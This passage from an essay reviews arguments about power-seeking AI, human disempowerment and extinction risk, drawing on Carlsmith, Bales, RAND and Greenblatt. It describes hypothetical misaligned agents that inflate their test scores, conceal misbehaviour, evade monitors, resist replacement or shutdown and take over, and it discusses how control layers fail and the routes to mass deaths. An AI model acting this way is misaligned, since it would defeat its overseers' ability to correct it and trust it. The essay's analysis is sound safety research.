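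Training might also teach a system never to consider grabbing power, even when this would serve its goal. Carlsmith regards this as possible but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking an option that was obvious from its own model of the world. Most people rarely consider murder as a way of getting what they want, which seems similar, but murder would not serve most people's goals anyway, so we can learn little from this comparison about a system whose goals would benefit from power.

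The best-known objection is also based on humans, who have goals and can plan, yet mostly don't try to rule the world. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with their odds of success. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In the discussion of Dung's argument, someone similarly objected that instrumental convergence "proves too much". The reply was that a single, unified human agent with enough power and no concern for other people plausibly would try to take control. This answer works, but it applies only to an AI system that is unified, powerful and wholly indifferent to human welfare, and a system that is misaligned in some smaller way may not meet those conditions.

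Carlsmith treats the thesis as an empirical claim about what such systems would usually do, and considers it one of the points where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead. That seems right. The thesis justifies looking for power-seeking but gives little reason to be sure that any particular system will seek power.

### Enough capability to succeed

Carlsmith requires only that the system outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as engineering, persuasion or hacking, not that it be a superintelligence. A system with one such skill might be much less dangerous than a system with several. An AI that excelled at cancer research but was hopeless at deception and military strategy could be very useful without being much of a threat.

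An AI that can outperform the best individual is still far from outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI of their own. Physical constraints also limit what intelligence can achieve. An AI can't develop new weapons by reasoning alone, because it also needs laboratory experiments, and these take time. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

The usual explanation of how misaligned AI could gain power is that there would be many copies of it. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so Dung expects that whoever can train a powerful system will also be able to run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would work quickly and never get tired. These advantages make up for many limitations, but Sienicki and Sienicki caution against counting copies as though they were independent experts. Copies may make the same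 mistakes and coordinate badly, and they still need electricity and permission to act.

How capable a system needs to be also depends on the defences it faces. A system that could have broken into any bank in 2021 might fail against a bank that uses equally good AI to find its own weaknesses. But greater capability helps with several steps towards gaining power, because a more capable system is better at passing tests, avoiding detection and using whatever it gains.

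### Access to the world

The most brilliant system can do little if nobody reads its output and it has no connection to anything. Stix and colleagues divide the external factors into three:

- The **deployment context** is the place where people use a system, together with the job they give it. An army might use AI to transcribe old documents or to help select targets. The environment is the same, but a fault in the targeting system could kill people.
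- **Affordances** are the means of affecting the world that a system has available, such as an email account, internet access or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are the actions that people have authorised it to take with those means. A system might be able to reach a social media site and have permission to read posts there, but not to publish any.

Stix and colleagues focus on these factors because researchers disagree about which capabilities, and at what level, would allow a system to cause a loss of control. A hospital can decide whether its scheduling system needs to send email without settling that disagreement. The general rule, from computer security, is to give a system only the permissions its task requires.

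Access is easy to limit, but Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken because every restriction makes a system less useful. Future systems might also find ways around restrictions or persuade their users to lift them. Even a system that can only produce text has influence if people act on what it writes.

Carlsmith illustrates the point about incentives with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists have engineered chimps that are cleverer than humans, and they keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps don't care about being helpful and would seize power if it brought them more food and entertainment. If a pandemic broke out and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, the pressure to use them would be enormous, and a politician or general who refused their help might soon lose to one who accepted it.

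Carlsmith thinks developers would rarely give this much access to a system they knew was misaligned, because a system that ignores instructions and cheats whenever it can is not much use. The danger comes from systems that do well in every test, either because the tests never included the situation in which they would misbehave or because the systems behave well in order to pass. Some developers might also suspect a problem and deploy the system anyway, for profit or because a rival is close behind.

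### Failed detection and correction

If a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can end the threat by shutting the system down. The system could continue only if it hid the attempt or people responded badly. A system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

Weaker systems will probably misbehave first, and clumsily, which is a strong reason for optimism because people will see the problem while they can still deal with it. Carlsmith calls such events "warning shots" and expects them to help, but doubts that they will be enough. Some developers will go ahead despite the warnings, and those who try to fix the problem may fail. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people catch. More capable systems should also make fewer visible mistakes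 whether or not their goals have improved, so a fall in incidents could mean either better alignment or better concealment.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. The comparison is sobering but slightly too pessimistic, because an AI disaster might be much more sudden and easier to trace to its cause. A company can also withdraw a product in a day, while nobody can shut down the world's coal plants that quickly. Drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, partly because regulators and courts would punish them if they did. The worry about concealment is harder to answer, because concealment would undermine the evidence that regulators and courts need.

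### From a local incident to a global one

Having more AI developers makes the earlier links more likely to hold but could make this one less likely. Dung's third premise requires only one misaligned system, and the more people can build powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will build a misaligned system. But there would also be many other AI systems, and people could use the aligned ones to find and fight the misaligned one.

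Dung doubts that aligned AI would save us. For it to do so, alignment would have to be fairly easy, lessons from weaker systems would have to carry over to stronger ones, the first developer to reach the dangerous level would have to be responsible, and its system would have to be able to stop other AI systems or protect humanity from them. These conditions are demanding, but they assume that a single early system protects the whole world. Thousands of less capable systems guarding banks, laboratories and power stations might not need to meet all of them.

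Carlsmith answers the same objection better, by pointing out that no single system has to win. Chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no one human rules the world. If developers everywhere used similar training methods, many of their systems might have similar flaws, including the AI that people relied on for defence. Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a tenuous position if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most of the growth in science, technology and the economy. That would be a far larger failure than one rogue system, and people would have had many chances to notice it developing.

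### When an ordinary fault is enough

Stix and colleagues warn of a "state of vulnerability", which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. It begins once an AI system has enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could obtain them without further help. People might create this state by giving AI important jobs and wide permissions, or a system might create it by getting around its restrictions.

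Misalignment could trigger a catastrophe, but so could a malfunction that has nothing to do with an AI's goals. In one harmless case, when users asked some early language models about a certain very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. A similarly odd fault in a system that controlled a country's electricity might do terrible damage, even if the system had exactly the goals its developers wanted. Solving alignment would therefore not make the state of vulnerability safe.

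An ordinary fault does not actively resist correction, which is what makes power-seeking so difficult to correct. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. A broken control system likewise doesn't adapt its behaviour to prevent repairs. For a fault to cause a lasting loss of control, the damage would probably have to spread faster than anyone could respond, or people would have to depend on the system too heavily to turn it off.

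Stix and colleagues argue that once society is in a state of vulnerability, most pathways eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that no fault will ever occur. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for precautions, but it does not show that disaster is likely. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand every year, it would add up to about 10 per cent over a century and approach certainty in the very long run. But if it started at one in a thousand and halved each year as people improved their defences, the total would stay below one in five hundred forever.

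They also treat some kind of malfunction as necessary for loss of control, which leaves out the passive form.

### A research agent with the wrong goal

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else sees them, mainly to speed up AI research. They worry that a company might unknowingly give this work to a system that covertly pursues misaligned goals. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

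Suppose such a company trains an agent to find better ways of training models, and rewards it whenever a new model does well on internal tests. The agent plans its experiments weeks ahead, so it meets the condition about planning. In training, high scores always came with better models, and the agent has learned to aim for the scores themselves.

This scenario could easily end without catastrophe. Engineers might notice that the latest models have record scores but are no better at their jobs, then change the tests and retrain the agent. Even if nobody notices, the agent may have no reason to seek power, because the easiest way to get a high score this week is usually to do good research or cheat a little on this week's test. In that case, the company would only waste some money on inflated results.

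The agent would have reason to go further only if its goal extended to scores in the distant future. Then more computing power would help it, and engineers would set it back by changing the tests or replacing it. It would have a reason to stop them but might not be able to, since skill at programming doesn't guarantee skill at conspiring. A failed attempt would also leave traces in the company's records.

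Limiting an AI agent's access could also stop it from gaining power. The agent needs to run experiments and edit code, but it doesn't need to alter test results, approve its own changes or influence its own retraining. Without those permissions, it can do much less to pursue a misaligned goal. A company in a hurry might grant them anyway, since waiting for human approval slows research.

The agent must also get past the people and programs that watch it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends several layers of protection, including tests for covert misbehaviour before internal use, strict rules about who and what may use the system, and a dedicated team and board to oversee it. For the agent to succeed, all the layers would have to fail together, which is unlikely if they have different weaknesses. It is more likely if the program that reviews the agent's work is a copy of the same model, or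 if engineers respond to the first sign of tampering by penalising only the kind they can see.

Even if this happens too, the result is still one company with misleading test scores and an agent that uses more computing power than it should. Most products would have no obvious way to spread such a problem, but this agent helps train its successors and could pass its goal on to them. The company might then sell those successors to customers around the world. Even then, other companies' systems, security teams and governments could resist their attempts to gain power, and they would still depend on human workers for many of the things they needed.

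In most versions of the story, the agent would have no reason to seek power, because it can inflate a score without any, and the story would stop there. In most of the rest, limited permissions or an engineer reading the records would stop the agent. The story would continue only if the company accidentally gave the agent a long-term goal, granted it loose permissions and reviewed its work badly. A company racing to beat a rival has a motive to loosen permissions and cut back reviews at the same time, so these failures are not independent.

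## When AI power means human disempowerment

If the agent's successors overcame all of this and gained a great deal of power, would humans lose theirs? Bales thinks this question has been neglected.

There is a very short argument that they would:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So somebody else will lose power, and that probably includes humans.

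Bales rejects this argument because "power" has different meanings in the first and second premises. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not do. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power, instrumental convergence, concerns power-to. But the first premise is false if "power" means power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer and gets rich can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover.

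The first premise isn't quite true of power-over either. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses this power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say they have lost power. Power-over takes power from people only when it is illegitimate. Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*, and it does fit the first premise, because nobody can dominate without someone else losing power.

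The argument therefore needs another step, such as showing that AI systems would come to dominate humans, or that humans would lose something when AI systems gained power-to.

### Three things humans could lose

An AI system that ran a country's banks and froze the account of anyone who campaigned to replace it would be dominating people. Under some theories of domination, it would dominate them even if it never froze an account, because it could do so at will. Bales thinks that AI systems would fairly clearly dominate humans in this weaker sense if they controlled the economy and the armed forces and could safely ignore human interests. He concentrates on the harder question of whether they would actually use their power over people.

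*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friendships and worthwhile things to do. People can be incapacitated even when nobody controls what they do. For example, if AI systems bought up a region's farmland and water for power stations and data centres, families there might go hungry.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of the Earth and run it well, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. People live good lives but have a say in almost nothing that happens. The permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe is similar but doesn't require a civilisation in space. A human dictator ruling the world would leave nearly everyone else powerless but would not disenfranchise humanity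 in Bales's sense, because a human would still make the decisions.

### Power over people

The first repaired argument starts from two reasons an AI system might seek power over humans. Human labour could help it achieve its goals, and humans who were free to act might switch it off or build a rival.

Whether this would be domination depends partly on what makes power legitimate. On one view, power is legitimate only if whoever holds it uses it for the benefit of those under it. An AI system that employed people purely for its own ends would therefore dominate them, however well it paid. On another view, it is enough that people actually benefit, so a good wage might make the arrangement legitimate. Bales prefers the first view.

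Domination of this kind might still leave people with decent lives. Working for an AI system could make them richer, and the system might be able to protect itself just by keeping a few dangerous technologies from humans, much as governments already do. To argue for large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement, Bales also assumes that some AI systems have *broadly-scoped goals*, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system has such a goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. It has a narrowly-scoped goal if it aims only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share.

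The money-making system would have reason to get as much work out of people as it could, to treat even slight interference as a threat, and to steer civilisation as a whole so that more of the world's resources went towards making money. The advice-giving system would have no reason to do any of this. But a very large number of systems with modest goals might together have these effects without any of them aiming to, as locusts can strip a field though each eats very little. Bales mentions this possibility and leaves it for separate study.

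The argument also depends on AI systems being neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system couldn't control humans. A sufficiently strong one would gain little by ruling us, because it could do any job better than we could and would face no threat from us. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through it. But the zone might not exist, because any system strong enough to control humanity might already be too strong to benefit much from doing so. Or a system might pass through the zone and then lose interest in us, and people could then regain power.

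Finally, the argument is most straightforward if force works better than trade. Countries often buy from each other what they could try to take by war, because war is expensive and even the stronger side may lose. An AI system that attacked humans would risk retaliation, and people could use the AI systems they still controlled or ally with some systems against others. Trade also gives each side a reason to keep the peace, though Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many others can raise it by making each partner easier to replace.

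Trade could still lead to disempowerment, since a rich trading partner can use economic pressure to control people. But someone who expects AI systems to trade would need a longer explanation of how disempowerment happens than someone who expects them to use force.

### Taking what people need

The second repaired argument is about resources. AI systems could gain power-to by acquiring money, land, factories or energy, and some ways of doing so would leave nobody with less. For example, a system that invented a better mining technique might leave more metal for everyone. But if it stole the metal, or bought up the only easily reached deposits, people would have less.

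Broadly-scoped goals matter here too. A system with modest goals needs only modest resources, so it would probably leave enough for everyone else, but a system whose goal is always better served by more resources would have no natural stopping point. Bales quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that humans are made of atoms the AI could use for something else, and replies that it is far from established that AI systems will have such extreme goals.

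This argument does not depend on the Goldilocks zone, because the system does not have to make people do anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. The builder neither needs nor fears the ants, but the flood still drowns them. A system far stronger than humans has less reason to rule them but can take their resources more easily, so greater capability weakens the other argument and strengthens this one.

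An AI system could disenfranchise humans without incapacitating them. If humans could retaliate with sufficiently destructive weapons, even a purely self-interested system that was able to take the Earth might leave it to them and use the rest of the galaxy, because taking the Earth wouldn't be worth the damage.

### Ten claims and an open question

Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for disempowerment relies, in three groups. The first concerns goals, the second explains why AI systems would be well placed to gain power, and the third concerns the circumstances in which they would do so. The claims matter most for *radical* disempowerment, in which, for example, nearly everyone loses the means to live well or humanity loses its say over civilisation. *Mild* disempowerment might only mean that AI employers had more control over their workers than they should. Bales does not sort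 the claims one by one, but the two arguments suggest this division:

| Group | Claim | Needed mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Some AI systems will be goal-driven | Mild and radical |
| Goals | Some of these will have broadly-scoped goals | Radical |
| Goals | Humans will lack the control needed to make these goals compatible with human flourishing | Mild and radical |
| Goals | These goals will give AI systems reason to seek power | Mild and radical |
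| Means | Some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks | Radical |
| Means | Goal-driven systems will outnumber humans | Radical |
| Means | Humans will voluntarily hand these systems substantial power | Mild and radical |
| Circumstances | There is a Goldilocks zone | Mild and radical, through power over people |
| Circumstances | Force will work better than peaceful cooperation | Radical, through power over people |
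| Circumstances | AI systems will seek power-to in situations where this disempowers others | Mild and radical, through resources |

Radical disempowerment does not require all ten claims to be true, and it would not be certain even if they were. The argument from resources, for example, does not depend on a Goldilocks zone or the superiority of force. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the probability of disempowerment by multiplying the probabilities of the ten claims.

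Bales considers the matter unsettled. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom's strong assumptions are right, the case for disempowerment is relatively strong, but the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

### Would AI systems want that much power?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, are more inclined to accept the strong assumptions. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, which are much like Bales's broadly scoped ones. "Maximise pleasure" is an open-ended goal, unlike "have fun tonight".

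Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer an objection from philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. He adds that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks, and that an AI system might do better to concentrate on its task. They reply that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better, and that disempowering humanity would have only small drawbacks for a system far enough ahead of us. They also argue that a system that could do many things at once wouldn't have to choose between its task and seeking power, just as people can get the water they need to stay alive without neglecting the rest of their health.

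The point about doing many things at once is a good one, but the point about cost depends on the assumption that the system is far ahead, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mostly take for granted. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, and suppose it could dominate humanity. This leaves open what a less capable system would do. They describe their argument as credible rather than established, and accept that systems with limited goals might be less inclined to seek extreme power.

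Another argument for worrying about disempowerment doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. If we learned that superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and could enslave us if they chose, and that every theory about their intentions was flawed, we would reasonably be alarmed. Humans need very particular conditions to flourish, and most goals don't involve preserving them. This is a good reason not to build a superintelligent AI without understanding it, but it doesn't establish how likely disempowerment is.

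### Would they fight or make a deal?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is one of several recent works that take up Bales's question about force and trade. It argues that force is the likely outcome under today's law, which treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the first system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

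They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then give a system computing power in exchange for a new cancer treatment. Both sides would gain from each trade, and over time continued trade could become worth far more to either side than defeating the other. A right not to be switched off would work less well on its own, because any benefit to AI systems would come at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI grew more capable. If this is right, whether force is more rewarding than trade depends partly on the law, which people can change in advance.

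*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the situation as a game with two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one violent. Each side does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. Rendall and colleagues likewise think both sides might have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Reassurance could prevent a war like that, but it would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking even if the other is peaceful.

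*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a standard model of war as a costly lottery. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything at stake, but war would destroy 20 per cent of it. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both than war, so there should be room for a deal.

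If each side instead believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Humans might also be overconfident. Goldstein acknowledges that the difficulty of predicting the result doesn't by itself make the two sides disagree. It could also make both more cautious.

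A harder problem is that the balance of power would keep changing. Humans might accept a fair deal today but expect the AI system to grow stronger and demand better terms next year, which would give them a reason to attack while they could still win. Some deals would themselves shift the balance. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch, for example, would give up some of the power it needed to enforce the rest of the agreement.

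AI systems might find it easier to make deals with each other than with humans. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. Humans would then have less hope of playing some systems off against others, since the systems might prefer allies whose promises they could trust.

Goldstein's model applies only to a wide middle range of AI power. If a system is far stronger than humans, the losses from a fight become too small to matter. So the model supports the argument through power over people by showing how, within something like the Goldilocks zone, the two sides could resort to force even when both would gain from a deal.

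### What would a much stronger AI leave us?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even an unstoppable AI system with no concern for humans might not take everything. If people could move to a rival system's territory, the AI would have to take less to keep them. Even if they had nowhere to go, it would have reason to tax them lightly enough that they kept working.

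Suppose seizing everything would give the system 100 units this year but only 10 in every later year, because people would stop producing much, while taxing would give it 40 every year. Seizing everything would then bring in 60 more units this year but 30 fewer in each later year. Taxing is better if the system values each year's units more than two-thirds as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to prefer taxing. In the model, the worst outcome happens only if the system is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor leave.

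Thompson therefore worries that training AI systems to pursue only short-term goals could backfire, whereas Bales's argument makes narrow goals look safer. Both can be right, because short-term goals differ in how much they require. A system that needs very little in the next hour has no reason to plunder anyone, while one trying to get as much as possible in that hour would gain nothing by leaving resources for later.

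Thompson presents this result as optimistic, and it does give a reason why a powerful AI system might keep people alive and productive. It is much less encouraging about disempowerment. In the version with no escape, humans have no choices at all, and Thompson says the same logic covers enslavement, which is domination in Bales's sense. The result also depends on humans producing something the system wants and would not rather make for itself.

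Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens when that assumption fails. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if there were no deal, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. A peaceful agreement could therefore leave humans worse off than they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI system that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as before only if

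share of resources humans need < AI's dependence on humans + cost humans can impose on AI.

Both terms on the right are fractions of what the AI system could produce. Suppose technology has made people so productive that they need only a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as they used to. If the system would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, a deal that keeps them that well off is possible, although a system with enough bargaining power might still give them less. If it would lose only 5 per cent, supporting them takes more than they contribute, so to get the same deal they would have to be able to inflict further losses of more than 5 per cent. That gets harder as AI grows, because the same act of sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of a larger output.

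A common defence of trade is *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, suggests that AI systems might leave some work to humans in the same way. Mohseni replies that the argument shows that human work would be worth something, but not that it would be worth enough to support the humans. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

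Contracts and property rights have the same weakness. They protect humans only as long as the AI system gains more from trading with them than from breaking the rules. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans. Laws could still protect people from such a system, but someone would have to enforce them against it. If the enforcer were another AI system, people would depend on that system's goals instead.

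Even while AI depends on human work, many workers may have little leverage. If several groups can supply the same thing, they will undercut each other until none of them gets more than it would without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, could do well for much longer, and everyone else would then depend on its goodwill.

Mohseni agrees with Bales that an AI system might simply leave humans alone, if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. It would not need to attack them to make them worse off, because it could outbid them for land and energy. Once it no longer needed or feared humans, they would be as well off as before AI only if it cared enough about them. For a fully independent system, Mohseni shows that the weight it gives to human welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least

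κ*h* / (κ*h* + *b*),

where κ is how much the system can achieve with each unit of resources, *h* is the share of resources humans need and *b* is how well off they were before AI. With *h* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.63, the minimum is 0.14 when κ is 1 and 0.94 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the minimum approaches 1 as κ grows, so a very capable system would have to care about almost nothing except human welfare.

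That conclusion depends on AI systems having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which are close to Bales's broadly-scoped ones. If the resources needed to meet human needs fell as fast as AI capability rose, κ*h* and the minimum would stay the same. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AI systems will have insatiable goals, and accepts that the assumption could be false.

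## From disempowerment to extinction or other lasting harm

People who lost power to AI systems might end up dead, poor or very comfortable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that several of the senses of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Classic arguments about power-seeking AI avoid this problem by making the strong claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue their goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity in an existentially catastrophic way. Because that claim already includes the lasting harm, anyone who doesn't accept it has to say which lasting harm would follow from disempowerment, and how.

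### Three endpoints

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the phrase in brackets grimly funny, because it is hard to say what would be similarly bad. Sienicki and Sienicki do have an answer. They treat two other endpoints as existential, and they define all three strictly:

- **Extinction** means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and whether it will be depends partly on what technology it has left.
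- **Irreversible collapse** means that people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. A dark age of five hundred years that ends in recovery does not qualify, and the recovered civilisation need not look like today's.
- **Permanent disempowerment** is the loss of influence already described, once no realistic way of reversing it remains. People could be numerous and rich.

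These outcomes can't be ranked by death toll, because a plague that killed nine people in ten might leave the survivors able to rebuild, while a permanent loss of influence might kill nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential only on the assumption that nothing else would carry on humanity's future, so someone who thought that digital descendants could do so would have to revise the classification.

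Permanence is the hardest part to support. If people had not recovered by the year 2300, they might still recover later. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent needs to explain why every way of recovering would remain blocked.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

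They examined nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate, and found nuclear war the least likely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Vermeer considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but thinks extinction would be difficult to achieve this way. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report could not determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out.

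Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles, but deliberately heating the planet with much stronger greenhouse gases could. The report calls this deliberate heating a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though it says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

An AI would need four things to succeed:

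1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would need to keep running without people to maintain it, because it would have to go on killing after society had started to collapse.

The fourth requirement is easy to underestimate. Data centres depend on power stations, which depend on workers, so an AI that killed most people too early would probably lose the electricity it needs to run.

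In Vermeer's summary, it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. That is fair, but the study also cast doubt on its own hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI does so. A single convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis, and the authors think they may have found one. They also concede that an actor could combine several methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the AI had stopped acting.

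### Conquest takes fewer deaths

An organisation that works on existential risk replied that RAND had chosen the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill all of their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. If an AI could take control of the world by killing a similarly small share of people, it could bring about extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

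A reader answered that RAND had deliberately limited its question and was not offering reassurance about nuclear war. RAND treats loss of control as a separate subject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers how governments and developers should prepare for it.

Both sides are right, because they are talking about different situations. RAND's study is evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone while people are still free to notice, hide and fight back. It provides little evidence about what an AI could do after taking over. A takeover would largely meet two of the four requirements, because the AI would already control the important physical systems and would have much less need to deceive anyone. It would still need a reason to cause extinction and a way to manage without human workers.

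The Rotterdam comparison has weaknesses. The Dutch had been fighting for several days, Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next, and most of the Dutch expected to survive a surrender. People who expected extermination would have less reason to give up. Allied armies also liberated the Netherlands within five years, whereas humanity would have no outside ally to liberate it. The example therefore shows that conquest can take little effort, but not how much effort an AI would need.

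The same critics objected that a superintelligent system could use methods other than the three RAND examined. That is true, but it applies to any list of methods, and it doesn't show how likely the unlisted ones are.

### Why kill people, and why spare them?

AI systems that were able to kill everyone would not necessarily have a reason to do so. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers their possible motives. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent.

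Greenblatt sees three ways in which people might die. Killing large numbers of them could make a takeover easier or the resulting power safer to hold, and failed attempts along the way could be deadly too. After a takeover, the AI systems might expand their industry until the Earth was uninhabitable. Training might also leave a system with some peculiar preference about humans that it could satisfy only by killing them or changing them beyond recognition. These are the guesses behind the total:

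| Cause | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| A preference for killing or remaking people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

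Industrial expansion matters most here. In Greenblatt's scenario, AI systems might boil the oceans with waste heat without intending extinction, simply because they had no reason to stop. RAND concluded that the three methods it examined could not plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it. The two views are compatible because they concern different stages, since RAND assumed that people could still respond and Greenblatt assumes that nobody can.

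People might survive because keeping them alive would take very few of an AI system's resources. Moving everyone into shelters while the system expanded around them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For a patient system with whole galaxies to settle, that delay would mean losing less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a tiny concern for humans might be enough for it to accept the delay. Keeping the Earth itself intact would mean a larger loss, but probably still less than a billionth.

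This seems to contradict Mohseni's result that a very capable system would have to care about almost nothing except human welfare. The main difference is how large the world's resources are compared with what humans need. In Mohseni's example, humans need a tenth of all resources. If they need only a billionth, and the other values stay the same (κ at 100 and *b* at 0.63), the minimum weight on human welfare falls from 0.94 to less than one in a million. Mohseni also requires that people be as well off as they were before AI, while Greenblatt requires only that they survive, even if in a shelter.

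A system might have this slight concern because of its training. It might also expect something in return, for example from aliens who would have wanted humanity to survive. Greenblatt includes *acausal trade* as one such exchange, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. This is very speculative, and it accounts for a large part of Greenblatt's optimism.

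Greenblatt put the chance of some such motive at about 85 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough. Patience matters here, as it does in Thompson's model, because an impatient system might not accept even a month's delay. AI systems might also be racing each other, so any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. Or a system might care slightly about humans but never get round to acting on it, much as people neglect easy things they would like to do.

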